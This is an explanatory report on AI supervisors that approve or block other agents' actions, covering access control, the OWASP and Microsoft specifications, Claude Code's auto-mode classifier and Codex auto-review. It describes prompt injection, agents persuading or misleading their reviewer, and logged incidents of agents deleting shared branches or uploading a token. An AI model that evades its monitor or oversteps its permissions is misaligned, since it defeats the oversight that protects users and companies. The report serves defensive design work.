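# AI systems that supervise other AI agents inside companies: real-time access decisions, power and accountability

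## What it means to put an AI in charge of other agents' access

Some companies now use one AI system, a supervisor, to control what their AI agents may do. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, such as running a command, reading a record or sending a file. The supervisor evaluates an action before it happens and can allow or block it.

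Suppose a company's sales agent is allowed to read customer records because it needs purchase histories to draft follow-up emails. An employee asks it to summarize the accounts in one region. Partway through, the agent asks to export the whole customer table to a file. A check of only the login and read permission would approve this, because the login is valid and the permission covers every record in the table. But the task needed only one region, and the file may be on its way out of the company. The agent may even be following an instruction it found in a customer's email. Distinguishing a sensible export from a leak requires knowing what the employee wanted and where the data will go, which the permission doesn't record.

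### Borrowed credentials

An agent can do little without access to the company's systems, and the quick way to provide it is to lend the agent access that already exists. *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how this is usually done. Employees give agents their own passwords. Developers give agents long-lived API keys, strings that let anyone who holds them use a service, and often leave the keys in configuration files and logs. Other agents run on an employee's laptop under the employee's account and can reach whatever that account can reach.

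Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that once an agent acts on a person's credential, nobody reading the logs can tell its actions from that person's. Enterprise Security Tech describes a criminal version of this problem, in which a hijacked agent with excessive permissions approves payments or alters contracts while its entries in the audit log look legitimate.

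A service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, fits better, but companies designed these accounts for software whose calls can all be found by reviewing the code. An agent's language model chooses actions while the agent runs. An agent may also exist only for one task, and anyone who can call an API can create one, so a control that requires a person to register each agent first will either delay the work or get skipped. Oswal and Cadeddu work at Aurite AI, which sells a system for this purpose, and they say they are reporting a design, not measured results, but their description of the mismatch doesn't depend on the product.

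The NIST post proposes treating each agent as an entity with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. The company could then tell from its logs which agent requested the export and on whose behalf, but it would still have to decide whether to allow it. A salesperson with the same permission could also copy the whole table, but few would do so by accident while writing a summary, as an agent might. Fisher and Galluzzo note that agents can try several routes to a goal, unpredictably and much faster than people, and use data or tools nobody expected them to touch.

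Standards bodies have not got far with this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, mostly asks questions, including how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment, and how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), has a summary of the comments and invites more. The practice guide that the concept paper promised has not yet been published.

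### From permission lists to judging each action

Access control began with fixed lists. For each file or database, an administrator wrote down who could read it and who could change it. Roles made the lists manageable because the administrator could attach permissions to a job, such as sales representative, and everyone in that job received them. Both methods are meant to follow least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces the rule to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic principles of secure system design. In practice, roles come to grant more access than a task needs. A sales role covers whatever a sales representative might need in a year, so an agent given that role to write one summary has access to everything the role covers.

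Security researchers have long known about the "confused deputy" problem, in which a caller with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse it on the caller's behalf. The sales agent becomes a confused deputy if a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to export the table and the agent follows it. Tallam argues that any agent acting for a chain of people and other agents could become one.

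For years companies did most of their checking at the edge of the network. An employee who logged in from inside could reach a broad collection of systems, and so could an attacker who got that far. Zero trust is a reaction against this. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the idea of limiting trust based on network location in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term. Google's BeyondCorp applied the idea by checking each request against the user's identity and the state of the device. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020; NIST Special Publication 800-207), the standard government account, compares the old arrangement to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is treated as trusted and can move freely among the gates. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects.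 A company following it should not assume that all of a person's later requests are equally valid just because that person has logged in.

The machinery has two main parts. A decision point makes the access decision, which is whether a person or program may have a resource now. An enforcement point holds the request in the software until that decision takes effect. Rose and colleagues distinguish two choices about how the decision point works. The first is whether it requires a request to meet every criterion or adds up weighted evidence into a score and compares the score with a threshold. The second is whether it judges each request alone or also considers the account's recent activity. Judging requests alone is faster, but it can miss an attacker who stays within the account's permissions.

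Their example resembles the sales agent's case. An employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day. If the number suddenly passes 100, a system that tracks history may raise an alert, but one that checks each request separately may treat them all as ordinary. So by 2020 the official guidance already went well beyond checking whether a login was valid. The context in this example is mostly quantity and timing, though. Someone preparing for an annual audit would set off the same alert as a thief, and a thief with the employee's credentials and laptop might avoid any alert by taking only 25 records a day. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with valid credentials may still be able to access whatever the account can.

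With agents, the access check moves closer still, to each step within a task. Tallam argues for this because the danger often lies in a sequence of actions that are each permitted. The sales agent may be allowed to read confidential records and to send files to outside partners, but perhaps it should not send files after reading those records in the same session. To apply that rule, the decision point needs a record of the session. Tallam would also have it track the whole chain of delegation, from the employee to the agent to any further agent, and give the last link only the authority that every earlier link holds. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the decision point should have other options, such as holding it, passing it to a human, or narrowing it so that the sales agent gets data only for the region it asked about.

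None of this strictly requires a second AI. Tallam's test implementation of the core engine makes decisions in a few millionths of a second, which is normal for ordinary code but far too fast for a language model. The test covers claims about the engine's internal workings, and Tallam leaves a trial with live agents to others. A rule about sessions works if someone has thought of it in advance. The case for a supervising model begins when the right answer depends on what the employee meant by "a summary of the accounts" and no one has written a rule for that.

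### The guardian agent and its market

The trade name for such a supervisor is "guardian agent", a term from the analyst firm Gartner. In its announcement of June 2025, Gartner (2025) described guardian agents as AI-based technologies for trustworthy and secure interactions with AI, ranging from assistants that help people review content to fully autonomous agents that redirect or block other agents' actions. It divided them into three types by use:

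- Reviewers check what an AI has produced, for accuracy and acceptable use. One of these would read the sales agent's finished summary.
- Monitors observe and track actions so that a person or another AI can follow up. A monitor would record the export and flag it, perhaps after the file had gone.
- Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent is working. Of the three, only a protector could itself stop the file.

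In *Taking a first step*, the consultancy Deloitte reports trying all three in lending operations. The difficulties it lists include keeping the guardian agents themselves under supervision and managing expectations "amid vendor hype".

Gartner also forecast that guardian agents would account for at least 10 to 15% of agentic AI markets by 2030. At the time, few companies had deployed many agents. In a webinar poll of 147 chief information officers and IT leaders that Gartner published with the forecast, half were still researching and experimenting, 24% had deployed fewer than a dozen agents, and 4% had deployed more than a dozen.

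In a market guide that followed in February 2026, Gartner estimated that guardian agents received under 1% of companies' agentic AI budgets and expected that share to reach 5 to 7% by 2028, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). Gartner also predicts that by 2029 guardian agents will lead more than 70% of companies to drop about half of the older security systems that now protect agent activity. The guide described current deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots", as quoted in a Hacker News article contributed by Orchid Security, a vendor in this market.

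These forecasts and categories come from Gartner, an analyst firm that named the product class and advises the companies that might buy it. Its spending forecasts don't measure whether the products block the right actions. Deloitte repeats the market forecast as fact, writing that guardian agents "will represent up to 15%" of the market, which drops the word "predicts" and turns Gartner's minimum into a maximum. Gartner's later release, *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026), predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps that they discover only after something has gone wrong in live use. The release usefully distinguishes what an agent can do on its own from what it has access to, and Gartner thinks failures are most likely where companies confuse the two.

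### Why breadth cuts both ways

To judge the export well, a supervisor has to see the employee's instruction, the records the agent has already read, and the file's destination. It also needs the authority to block the export. If the company's agents work across several cloud providers and pass tasks to one another, a supervisor confined to one provider will miss some of this information. The market guide therefore calls for a neutral layer of guardian agents that enforces its rules across all providers. Orchid Security sells identity infrastructure and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the basic reasoning is sound, because a supervisor cannot stop an export through a system it doesn't monitor.

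The same breadth makes any fault in the supervisor damaging. Rose and colleagues describe the risks for the decision point in a zero trust network, through which every connection must pass. An administrator who can edit its rules can make unapproved changes, or an honest mistake that disrupts the whole company. An attacker who takes over the components that carry out its decisions can open resources that should stay closed. If the decision point becomes unreachable, work may stop everywhere. The activity records it collects to judge context are also worth stealing. Rose and colleagues mainly had conventional software in mind, but a short passage deals with AI and other automated agents that administer access. The biggest risk they see there is that such an agent will mistake harmless actions for attacks, or attacks for normal activity. They add that an attacker might trick the agent into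 granting more access.

Gartner's guide contains the same tension. It calls for a layer across all providers, but warns that without independent safeguards supervisory agents "could inadvertently introduce new errors, vulnerabilities, or compliance challenges", and it recommends monitoring those agents in real time and keeping tamper-proof logs of them. A company could reduce the danger by letting the supervisor see and block less, but then the supervisor would be unable to tell where the file was going or unable to stop it.

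### Who has the last word

How serious this problem is depends on whether a rule, a person or a model makes the final decision, and the label "guardian agent" tends to obscure this choice.

A company can control agents' access with fixed rules alone. A fixed rule involves no model judgement and always gives the same answer for the same input. For example, a rule might let the sales agent export up to 200 records, and only to company storage. Anyone can read the rule afterwards and see why the export failed. The system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe works in a similar way. It refuses any action that no policy permits, and when an agent attempts a type of action the system has no definition for, it records the type so that an operator can decide whether to define it. Adding to the policy only after refusals is slow for anyone who needs an unanticipated action immediately, and it leaves no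 room for requests that are unusual but reasonable. Fixed rules also leave control concentrated. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that every action has to wait for their enforcement point, and that it blocks everything when it fails, so an outage stops every agent at once.

A model can also advise while a human decides. The model reads the export request, notes that the task concerned one region, and asks the employee or a security analyst to decide. Passing a decision to a human in this way is called escalation, and a supervisor that rules on easy cases itself may escalate the hard ones. This keeps a responsible person involved, but the agent has to wait for that person's answer. It also depends on the person reading the request. Fisher and Galluzzo doubt that people will do so when requests are frequent, and compare the result to attacks in which criminals flood an employee with login prompts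 until the employee taps "approve". The habit of approving without reading is called approval fatigue.

Finally, a company can let the model decide whether to allow the export, based on the request and its context. No human is involved unless the model escalates. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both agents for writing software, have supervisors of this kind built in. Companies can also combine the designs, using fixed rules for clear cases and a model for the rest. Deloitte notes that a guardian agent can either escalate or act alone, depending on how complex or ambiguous the work is. But wherever the model makes the final decision, that decision takes effect at once. A mistaken approval lets the customer table out before anyone checks, while a mistaken block keeps an employee with a legitimate reason for the export from doing their job, perhaps with nobody to ask why.

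## How a supervising AI decides on one action

When the sales agent asks to export the customer table, its language model has only produced text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as which table to copy and where to put the file. No data leaves the company until another program, the host, carries out the request, so the company can put its enforcement point in the host. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which the host runs a short piece of code, called a hook, before each action. The hook sends the tool's name, its arguments, the agent's identity and the earlier turns of the conversation to a separate guardian agent.

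Fixed rules can settle clear cases first, such as an export to a personal email account. An export of the customer table to a storage folder may fit no rule, so the host assembles evidence for the supervisor. This includes the employee's instruction and the exact command, and perhaps the earlier steps of the session and a label showing how sensitive the table is. The system's designers choose this evidence, and their choice largely determines which mistakes the supervisor can catch.

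Help Net Security's *Obsidian expands AI agent security with runtime policy enforcement* describes a commercial product that follows this pattern in ordinary business software. Obsidian Security's decision engine bases each decision on who is behind the agent, that person's employment record, the permissions in each application, and the company's labels for sensitive data. A company could use it to block highly sensitive files for any agent acting for someone outside the executive team. Enforcement points in several applications send their requests to the engine and apply its decisions. A gateway that handles only the traffic could identify the requested file but not the person the agent was acting for. The article relays a vendor's announcement and includes no measurements of how well the engine decides.

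The supervisor returns a decision, usually with a reason. The host then runs the export or blocks it, sends the outcome to the agent, and logs the request and the decision.

### Five verdicts and two specifications

Vendors have tended to build these steps differently, so a company with agents from four vendors may need four sets of controls. Two specifications with nearly the same name are meant to fix this. The first is the Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security flaws. Fogel dates the standard's first public version to 27 May 2026, writing for Pillar Security, a security vendor and founding contributor to the standard. Forkast reports that another security company, Zenity, originally developed it and that it came under OWASP in September.

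The standard fixes the format of the messages between host and guardian, so that one guardian could supervise agents from different makers. It leaves the company to decide what to forbid. Under the *Agent Control Standard*, a guardian can answer a request in five ways:

- **Allow.** The host runs the export as the agent requested it.
- **Deny.** The host does not run it.
- **Modify.** The guardian changes the request, and the host runs the changed version.
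- **Ask.** The guardian puts the decision to a person, such as the employee who set the task.
- **Defer.** The guardian postpones its ruling until more information arrives, a person approves, or time runs out.

OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, which uses the same hooks and guardian, has an example of "modify" similar to the sales agent's case. An agent asks a database for everything it holds on every customer. The guardian replaces this with a query for the names and ID numbers of at most 100 customers and says the change is meant to avoid full exposure. This is much safer, but the 100 customers could live anywhere, and a sales agent that didn't take the change into account would write a confident summary of the wrong accounts. The agent therefore needs the reason for the change along with the result.

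"Defer" is the least settled of the five. Version 0.1.0 requires every guardian to support it but doesn't specify whether the agent should wait for a final ruling or send the missing information itself, so two products could follow the standard and still fail to complete a deferred request together.

Under the standard, the host and guardian also keep a log to which they can only add entries. Each entry feeds into a running hash, a short fingerprint computed from everything logged so far. If someone later alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The standard's mandatory core requires only that the fingerprint cover the facts about each step. It recommends covering the content of the request too, but only an optional audit profile requires this. A company that meets only the core requirements might be able to prove that its guardian allowed an export at a certain time, but not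 which table the agent asked for.

Microsoft's version, the Agent Control Specification, standardizes how a host consults a company's policies. The company writes a manifest, a file that lists the points at which to run a check, the policy to apply at each, and the facts that the policy receives. The eight possible points range from the agent's startup, through each call to a model or tool, to its shutdown. In Microsoft's example, the manifest for an email agent has one rule, checked before a tool runs, that denies any message to an outside recipient. A team can move the agent to another programming language and keep the same manifest and verdicts.

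Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, documentation for a public preview that may still change, lists somewhat different verdicts from OWASP's: allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform. "Transform" corresponds to OWASP's "modify", and "escalate" to its "ask". "Warn" lets the action proceed but records or displays a warning.

A language model has a smaller part in Microsoft's design than in the supervisors discussed below. It can read the export request and attach a note, for example that the export goes beyond the task, but a policy written in a conventional rule language then determines the verdict. Microsoft calls the process deterministic, but the note is one of the policy's inputs, so the verdict may change if the model judges the same export differently another time. The system keeps no memory between checks, so the host must supply the session's history each time. A rule against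 sending files after reading confidential records will fail if the host omits the reading from that history.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it originally asked the developer before most commands. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and has since made the default for interactive sessions, a second model decides instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehavior. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent tried to help but went further than the user meant. It tuned the supervising model mainly to catch overeagerness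 and honest mistakes, but the same blocks apply if an attacker has misled the agent or the agent is pursuing a goal of its own.

Most actions never reach the supervising model, because Claude Code sorts them into three tiers. The first covers a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any commands the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions. Permission to run any Python program, for instance, would let the most dangerous commands skip review, because such a program can do almost anything. Anthropic admits that its list of overly broad permissions will always be incomplete. User rules that forbid an action or require a prompt still apply, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

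The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also skip the model because developers keep a history of their code and can inspect or undo a bad edit. This speeds up ordinary programming, but it relies on mistakes being reversible, so the same reasoning would not apply to a folder of customer records that outsiders can read. Everything else falls into the third tier and goes to the supervising model: shell commands, web requests, connections to outside tools, file operations beyond the project, and the creation of further agents.

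Anthropic calls this model the classifier. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and the documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, yes or no, on whether to block the action, and is instructed to err toward blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the classifier reviews the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the system can reuse nearly all of the processing from the first.

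Splitting the decision into two stages saves time and money, since the model reasons at length only about actions it has already flagged. It also reduces needless blocks, from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4% in Anthropic's own test. However, the second stage releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught, and it can't block any that the first missed, because it never receives them.

### What the classifier may read

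The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes all tool output from the classifier's input, along with everything the agent has written about its actions.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. An agent might write that the user implicitly agreed earlier, or that a file certainly belongs to it, and a classifier that read this might accept it. Removing the tool results protects against prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack from the sales agent's email. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret settings to a web address for validation. The classifier sees only the user's request and the agent's command to send secrets to an outside address, not the file, and that command is plainly wrong whatever prompted it.

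Without the tool results, the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up correctly or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation partly because of its tests. When it also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, performance on real cases of overeagerness fell. When it supplied only the agent's actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

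Keeping hostile text from the classifier doesn't protect the agent, which still has to read files and web pages. A separate probe therefore scans tool results before the agent receives them and adds a warning to anything that looks like a hijacking attempt. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe, steer the agent, and produce an action that looks both safe and wanted to a classifier that never read the attacker's text.

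Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context as selected facts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the classifier checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. It also receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. This seems a sensible compromise, since an attacker has far less room to plant an argument in a fact about a destination than in the full text of a web page.

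### Rules inside the judgement

The classifier's instructions are a fixed template with three parts that a user or company can edit: which systems count as trusted, what to block, and which exceptions to allow. Under the template, the classifier should judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess what the script does. It should also treat a chain of commands as one action, so that it doesn't approve a destructive last command because the first one is harmless.

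The classifier has more than twenty default block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups. The first covers destroying data or sending it outside, for example by mass-deleting cloud storage. The second covers weakening security, such as by switching off logs or editing the agent's own permissions. The third deals with trust and stops the agent from running code from unfamiliar sources or searching for passwords it might use. The fourth protects other people's work, so the agent may not skip a review or change shared resources it didn't create. Narrow exceptions allow routine steps, including installing software the project already lists as a requirement. The classifier checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, then the user's intent.

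After a block, Claude Code sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the decision. A mistaken block usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and the user takes over. If no user is present, the process ends. The limit of three stops an agent that keeps trying to do one forbidden thing, and the limit of 20 stops one that alternates between permitted and forbidden steps. A very long session could also reach 20 through mistaken blocks alone. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

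### Codex and the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex instead enforces its limits at the boundary of a sandbox, the software enclosure where it normally works. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Until April 2026, a user could either approve each step outside the sandbox or remove the limits altogether. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) introduced a third option in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, in which a separate Codex agent decides whether to approve each of these steps. They separate the two roles because the main agent's training rewards finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as another obstacle.

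According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the main triggers for a review are a command that needs to run outside the sandbox, a blocked network request, an edit outside the permitted folders, a visit to a new website, and a call to a connected application that requires approval. The reviewer never judges actions that the sandbox already permits. Turning on the feature doesn't enlarge the sandbox and only changes who decides whether the agent may act outside it.

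Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, the agent continued in a safer way, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. The reviewer therefore reduced interruptions from 720 to 3, although OpenAI notes that the proportions depend on the work and on how a company sets up its sandbox. The snapshot doesn't show whether all 713 approvals were right.

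Nearly 93% of the actions got no individual judgement, so they were safe only as far as the sandbox limited what they could do. A fixed boundary has the advantage that it can't misread a request. But if a user draws it too widely, for instance by allowing every command that starts with "python", the reviewer will never receive the actions that most need reviewing. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had rules like this.

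The Codex reviewer also reads more than Claude Code's classifier. It gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant actions and tool results, and the exact request, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, so it could find out who owns job abc123, but it rarely uses this ability. The transcript also exposes it to the agent's account of events and to hostile text in tool results, both of which Anthropic chose to remove from its classifier's input. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether the extra evidence was the cause.

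When the reviewer denies an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex aborts the current turn after 3 denials in a row or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. Unlike Claude Code's session total, the second count drops old denials, so a long session with occasional denials can continue. The user can also approve a denied action for one retry. The reviewer then considers the action again in light of that approval, but can still deny it if the company's policy doesn't let users override that type of denial. Codex saves transcripts of the reviews by default, so a user can study past decisions before changing the policy.

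### The export request under each system

Anthropic and OpenAI built these supervisors for programming, but the two agents they supervise can also connect to business software. Suppose the sales agent ran on each of those agents in turn when it asked to export the whole table.

In Claude Code, an export through a database connector would go to the classifier, along with the employee's request. The classifier would not receive the customer's email with the hidden instruction, or any claim by the agent that it needs the full table for comparison. The first stage would probably flag the export, because the request covers one region and the command covers all customers. The second stage's decision would then depend on where the file is going. If it is going to an outside address, auto mode now treats the export as a "hard deny", a category that the classifier should never approve even when the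 user asks. Company storage also counts as outside unless someone has listed it as trusted. If it is listed, no data leaves the company, and the only problem is that the export includes customers from other regions. The strict reading of intent would favor a block, but that verdict is harder to predict because the copy destroys nothing and stays within trusted systems. A blocked agent would most likely try again with a filter for the region.

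In Codex, the review could come later. If the database connector doesn't require approval and the agent saves the table in its own working folder, nothing is reviewed at that stage. The sandbox then holds a complete copy of the customer table, which breaks least privilege but isn't a leak. The reviewer would step in when the agent tried to send the file over the network. If it saw the customer's email, it might recognize that the instruction to export came from a stranger, or the email might mislead it. OpenAI's default policy aims to block private data from going to untrusted destinations, so a denial is the expected result. An employee who wanted the full export could approve that exact action once and have the reviewer look at it again.

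Neither system would quietly narrow the query, as an OWASP guardian could. Both block and leave the agent to propose something better.

### When vague words meet a drastic act

So far the employee's request has been clear. Often it isn't, and then the supervisor has to decide what the user agreed to.

In one incident in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and it can exist on one developer's machine or on a server that the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion couldn't be undone, and the user may have meant only the local copies. Under the classifier's instructions, the user's words set what the agent may do, and anything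 the agent chooses itself is unauthorized until the user confirms it. For example, a user who writes "can we fix this?" hasn't ordered a repair.

agentgateway (2026), a project that routes traffic between agents and their tools, gives an example that points the other way. Deleting database records looks dangerous in isolation, but if the user has said "clean up my test data", blocking the deletion is wrong. The two requests have almost the same form and call for opposite rulings. One difference is that the second user named what to delete and said whose it was. Even so, someone has to establish that these particular records are test data. Among the honest mistakes Anthropic wants to catch is an agent that takes a shared resource for a test one, and a classifier without tool results can't check. When the context doesn't settle the matter, agentgateway recommends suspending the action and asking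 a person.

In most of the dangerous approvals that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it took approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This isn't surprising, because a classifier that required users to name every drastic step would be safer but would also block many steps that users intended and hadn't thought to spell out.

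Consent is harder to trace when one agent delegates to another. The second agent gets its task from the first, and to a classifier watching only the second, those instructions look like the user's own. The first agent could therefore make its own bad idea look like an order from the user. To prevent this, Claude Code checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the original request is still available for comparison. It checks again when the second agent finishes, in case something that agent read has hijacked it, but this second check only attaches a warning to the results.

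It is easier to judge what a user has authorized when the request states a limit. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because "read-only" left little to interpret. Hard denies block certain actions whether or not the user consents, so a user with a good reason to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

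When Claude is unsure which branches to delete, it can ask the user, but according to Anthropic, auto mode also nudges it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Claude is then more likely to guess what the user meant, and the classifier has to judge the guess from the same few words.

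## The case for machine supervision: volume, speed and inattentive reviewers

A company could have an employee approve every action instead of relying on an AI supervisor's guesses about consent. The usual objections are that agents send too many requests, that people stop reading them, and that agents act faster than people can respond. The evidence that people stop reading requests is much stronger than the evidence for the other two objections.

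### The arithmetic of human review

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent makes 500 requests a day that someone should review, and each review takes 20 seconds. That comes to about 2,800 hours of review a day. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours of a working day, the company needs about 460 full-time reviewers.

Twenty seconds is a realistic figure. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, and 33.2 seconds with one that also showed the user's original instruction and the relevant history. At 33.2 seconds per decision, the company's total would rise to about 4,600 hours a day.

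Chris Hughes, a vice president at the security company Zenity, calls this the "oversight arithmetic problem" in SC Media's *How humans will help manage the emergence of Guardian Agents* and concludes that human approval doesn't scale. The multiplication is right, but the result depends heavily on how many actions need review. In OpenAI's snapshot, the Codex sandbox left only 7.2% of actions for review. If the 500 requests were all of an agent's actions and a sandbox had the same effect, each agent would send 36 requests a day, and the company would need 200 hours of review, or about 33 people.

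The review workload also depends on who does the reviewing. With coding agents, the person who set the task usually answers the agent's approval requests. If 1,000 employees each had one agent, they would each spend nearly three hours a day on 500 requests, but only 12 minutes on 36. So volume rules out human approval for a company that has many agents per employee and few fixed limits on them. Other companies would have time for human approval, but it would be useful only if the reviews were good.

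### Approving without reading

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported when it first described auto mode. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are inattentive, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. The automated reviewer in Codex approves about 99%. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse would be a better measure of their attention.

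A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Without a supervising model, the commands that agents run for these users would often get no review.

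Both habits appear in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing only the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where harm occurred, they can't show how often prompts prevented it.

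People also seem to relax with experience. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, an earlier Anthropic study found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may now watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving actions in advance, which works for correcting a bad edit but is too late once a file has leaked.

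*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar drift among people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% began approving more and 35% less. Growing trust in the agents could also explain this trend, but the reviewers' comments suggest habit more than a considered change of mind. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tool that learns what to allow from a user's past approvals could therefore permanently allow actions that the user approved out of fatigue.

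### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic tested attention directly in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

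The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it can't be the main reason the testers did so badly, because even early in a session they approved about five commands in six. Some may not have recognized the danger, and others may never have meant to read the prompts. The size of the decline is also a little uncertain. People who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among the testers who reached 50, unless the vendor placed the commands at random.

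The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned it and sells the product that won. The testers were not working in their own code, and most developers would probably look harder at a command that could wipe out a week of their own work. Clearly dangerous commands are easier for a classifier to catch than subtle ones, and auto mode does worse on some harder tests. Because the comparison counted only dangerous commands, a supervisor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

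Independent studies find more careful reviewers. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the 20 participants who saw the conventional prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time.

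These results show that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention. But half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were bad, as were 7 of the 18 in Yan's, and supervising was the participants' only job. In an office, bad requests are rare and each prompt interrupts other work, which is closer to the conditions in Anthropic's study. Yan's figure also doesn't separate missed dangers from personal preferences. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them may have liked the idea.

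Yan also tested combining a model with human review. The model let 8 of the 18 actions run and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Participants blocked those 7 actions 53.9% of the time. If the model had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all 7, but also 3 of the 11 actions that the task required.

### Harm in ordinary sessions

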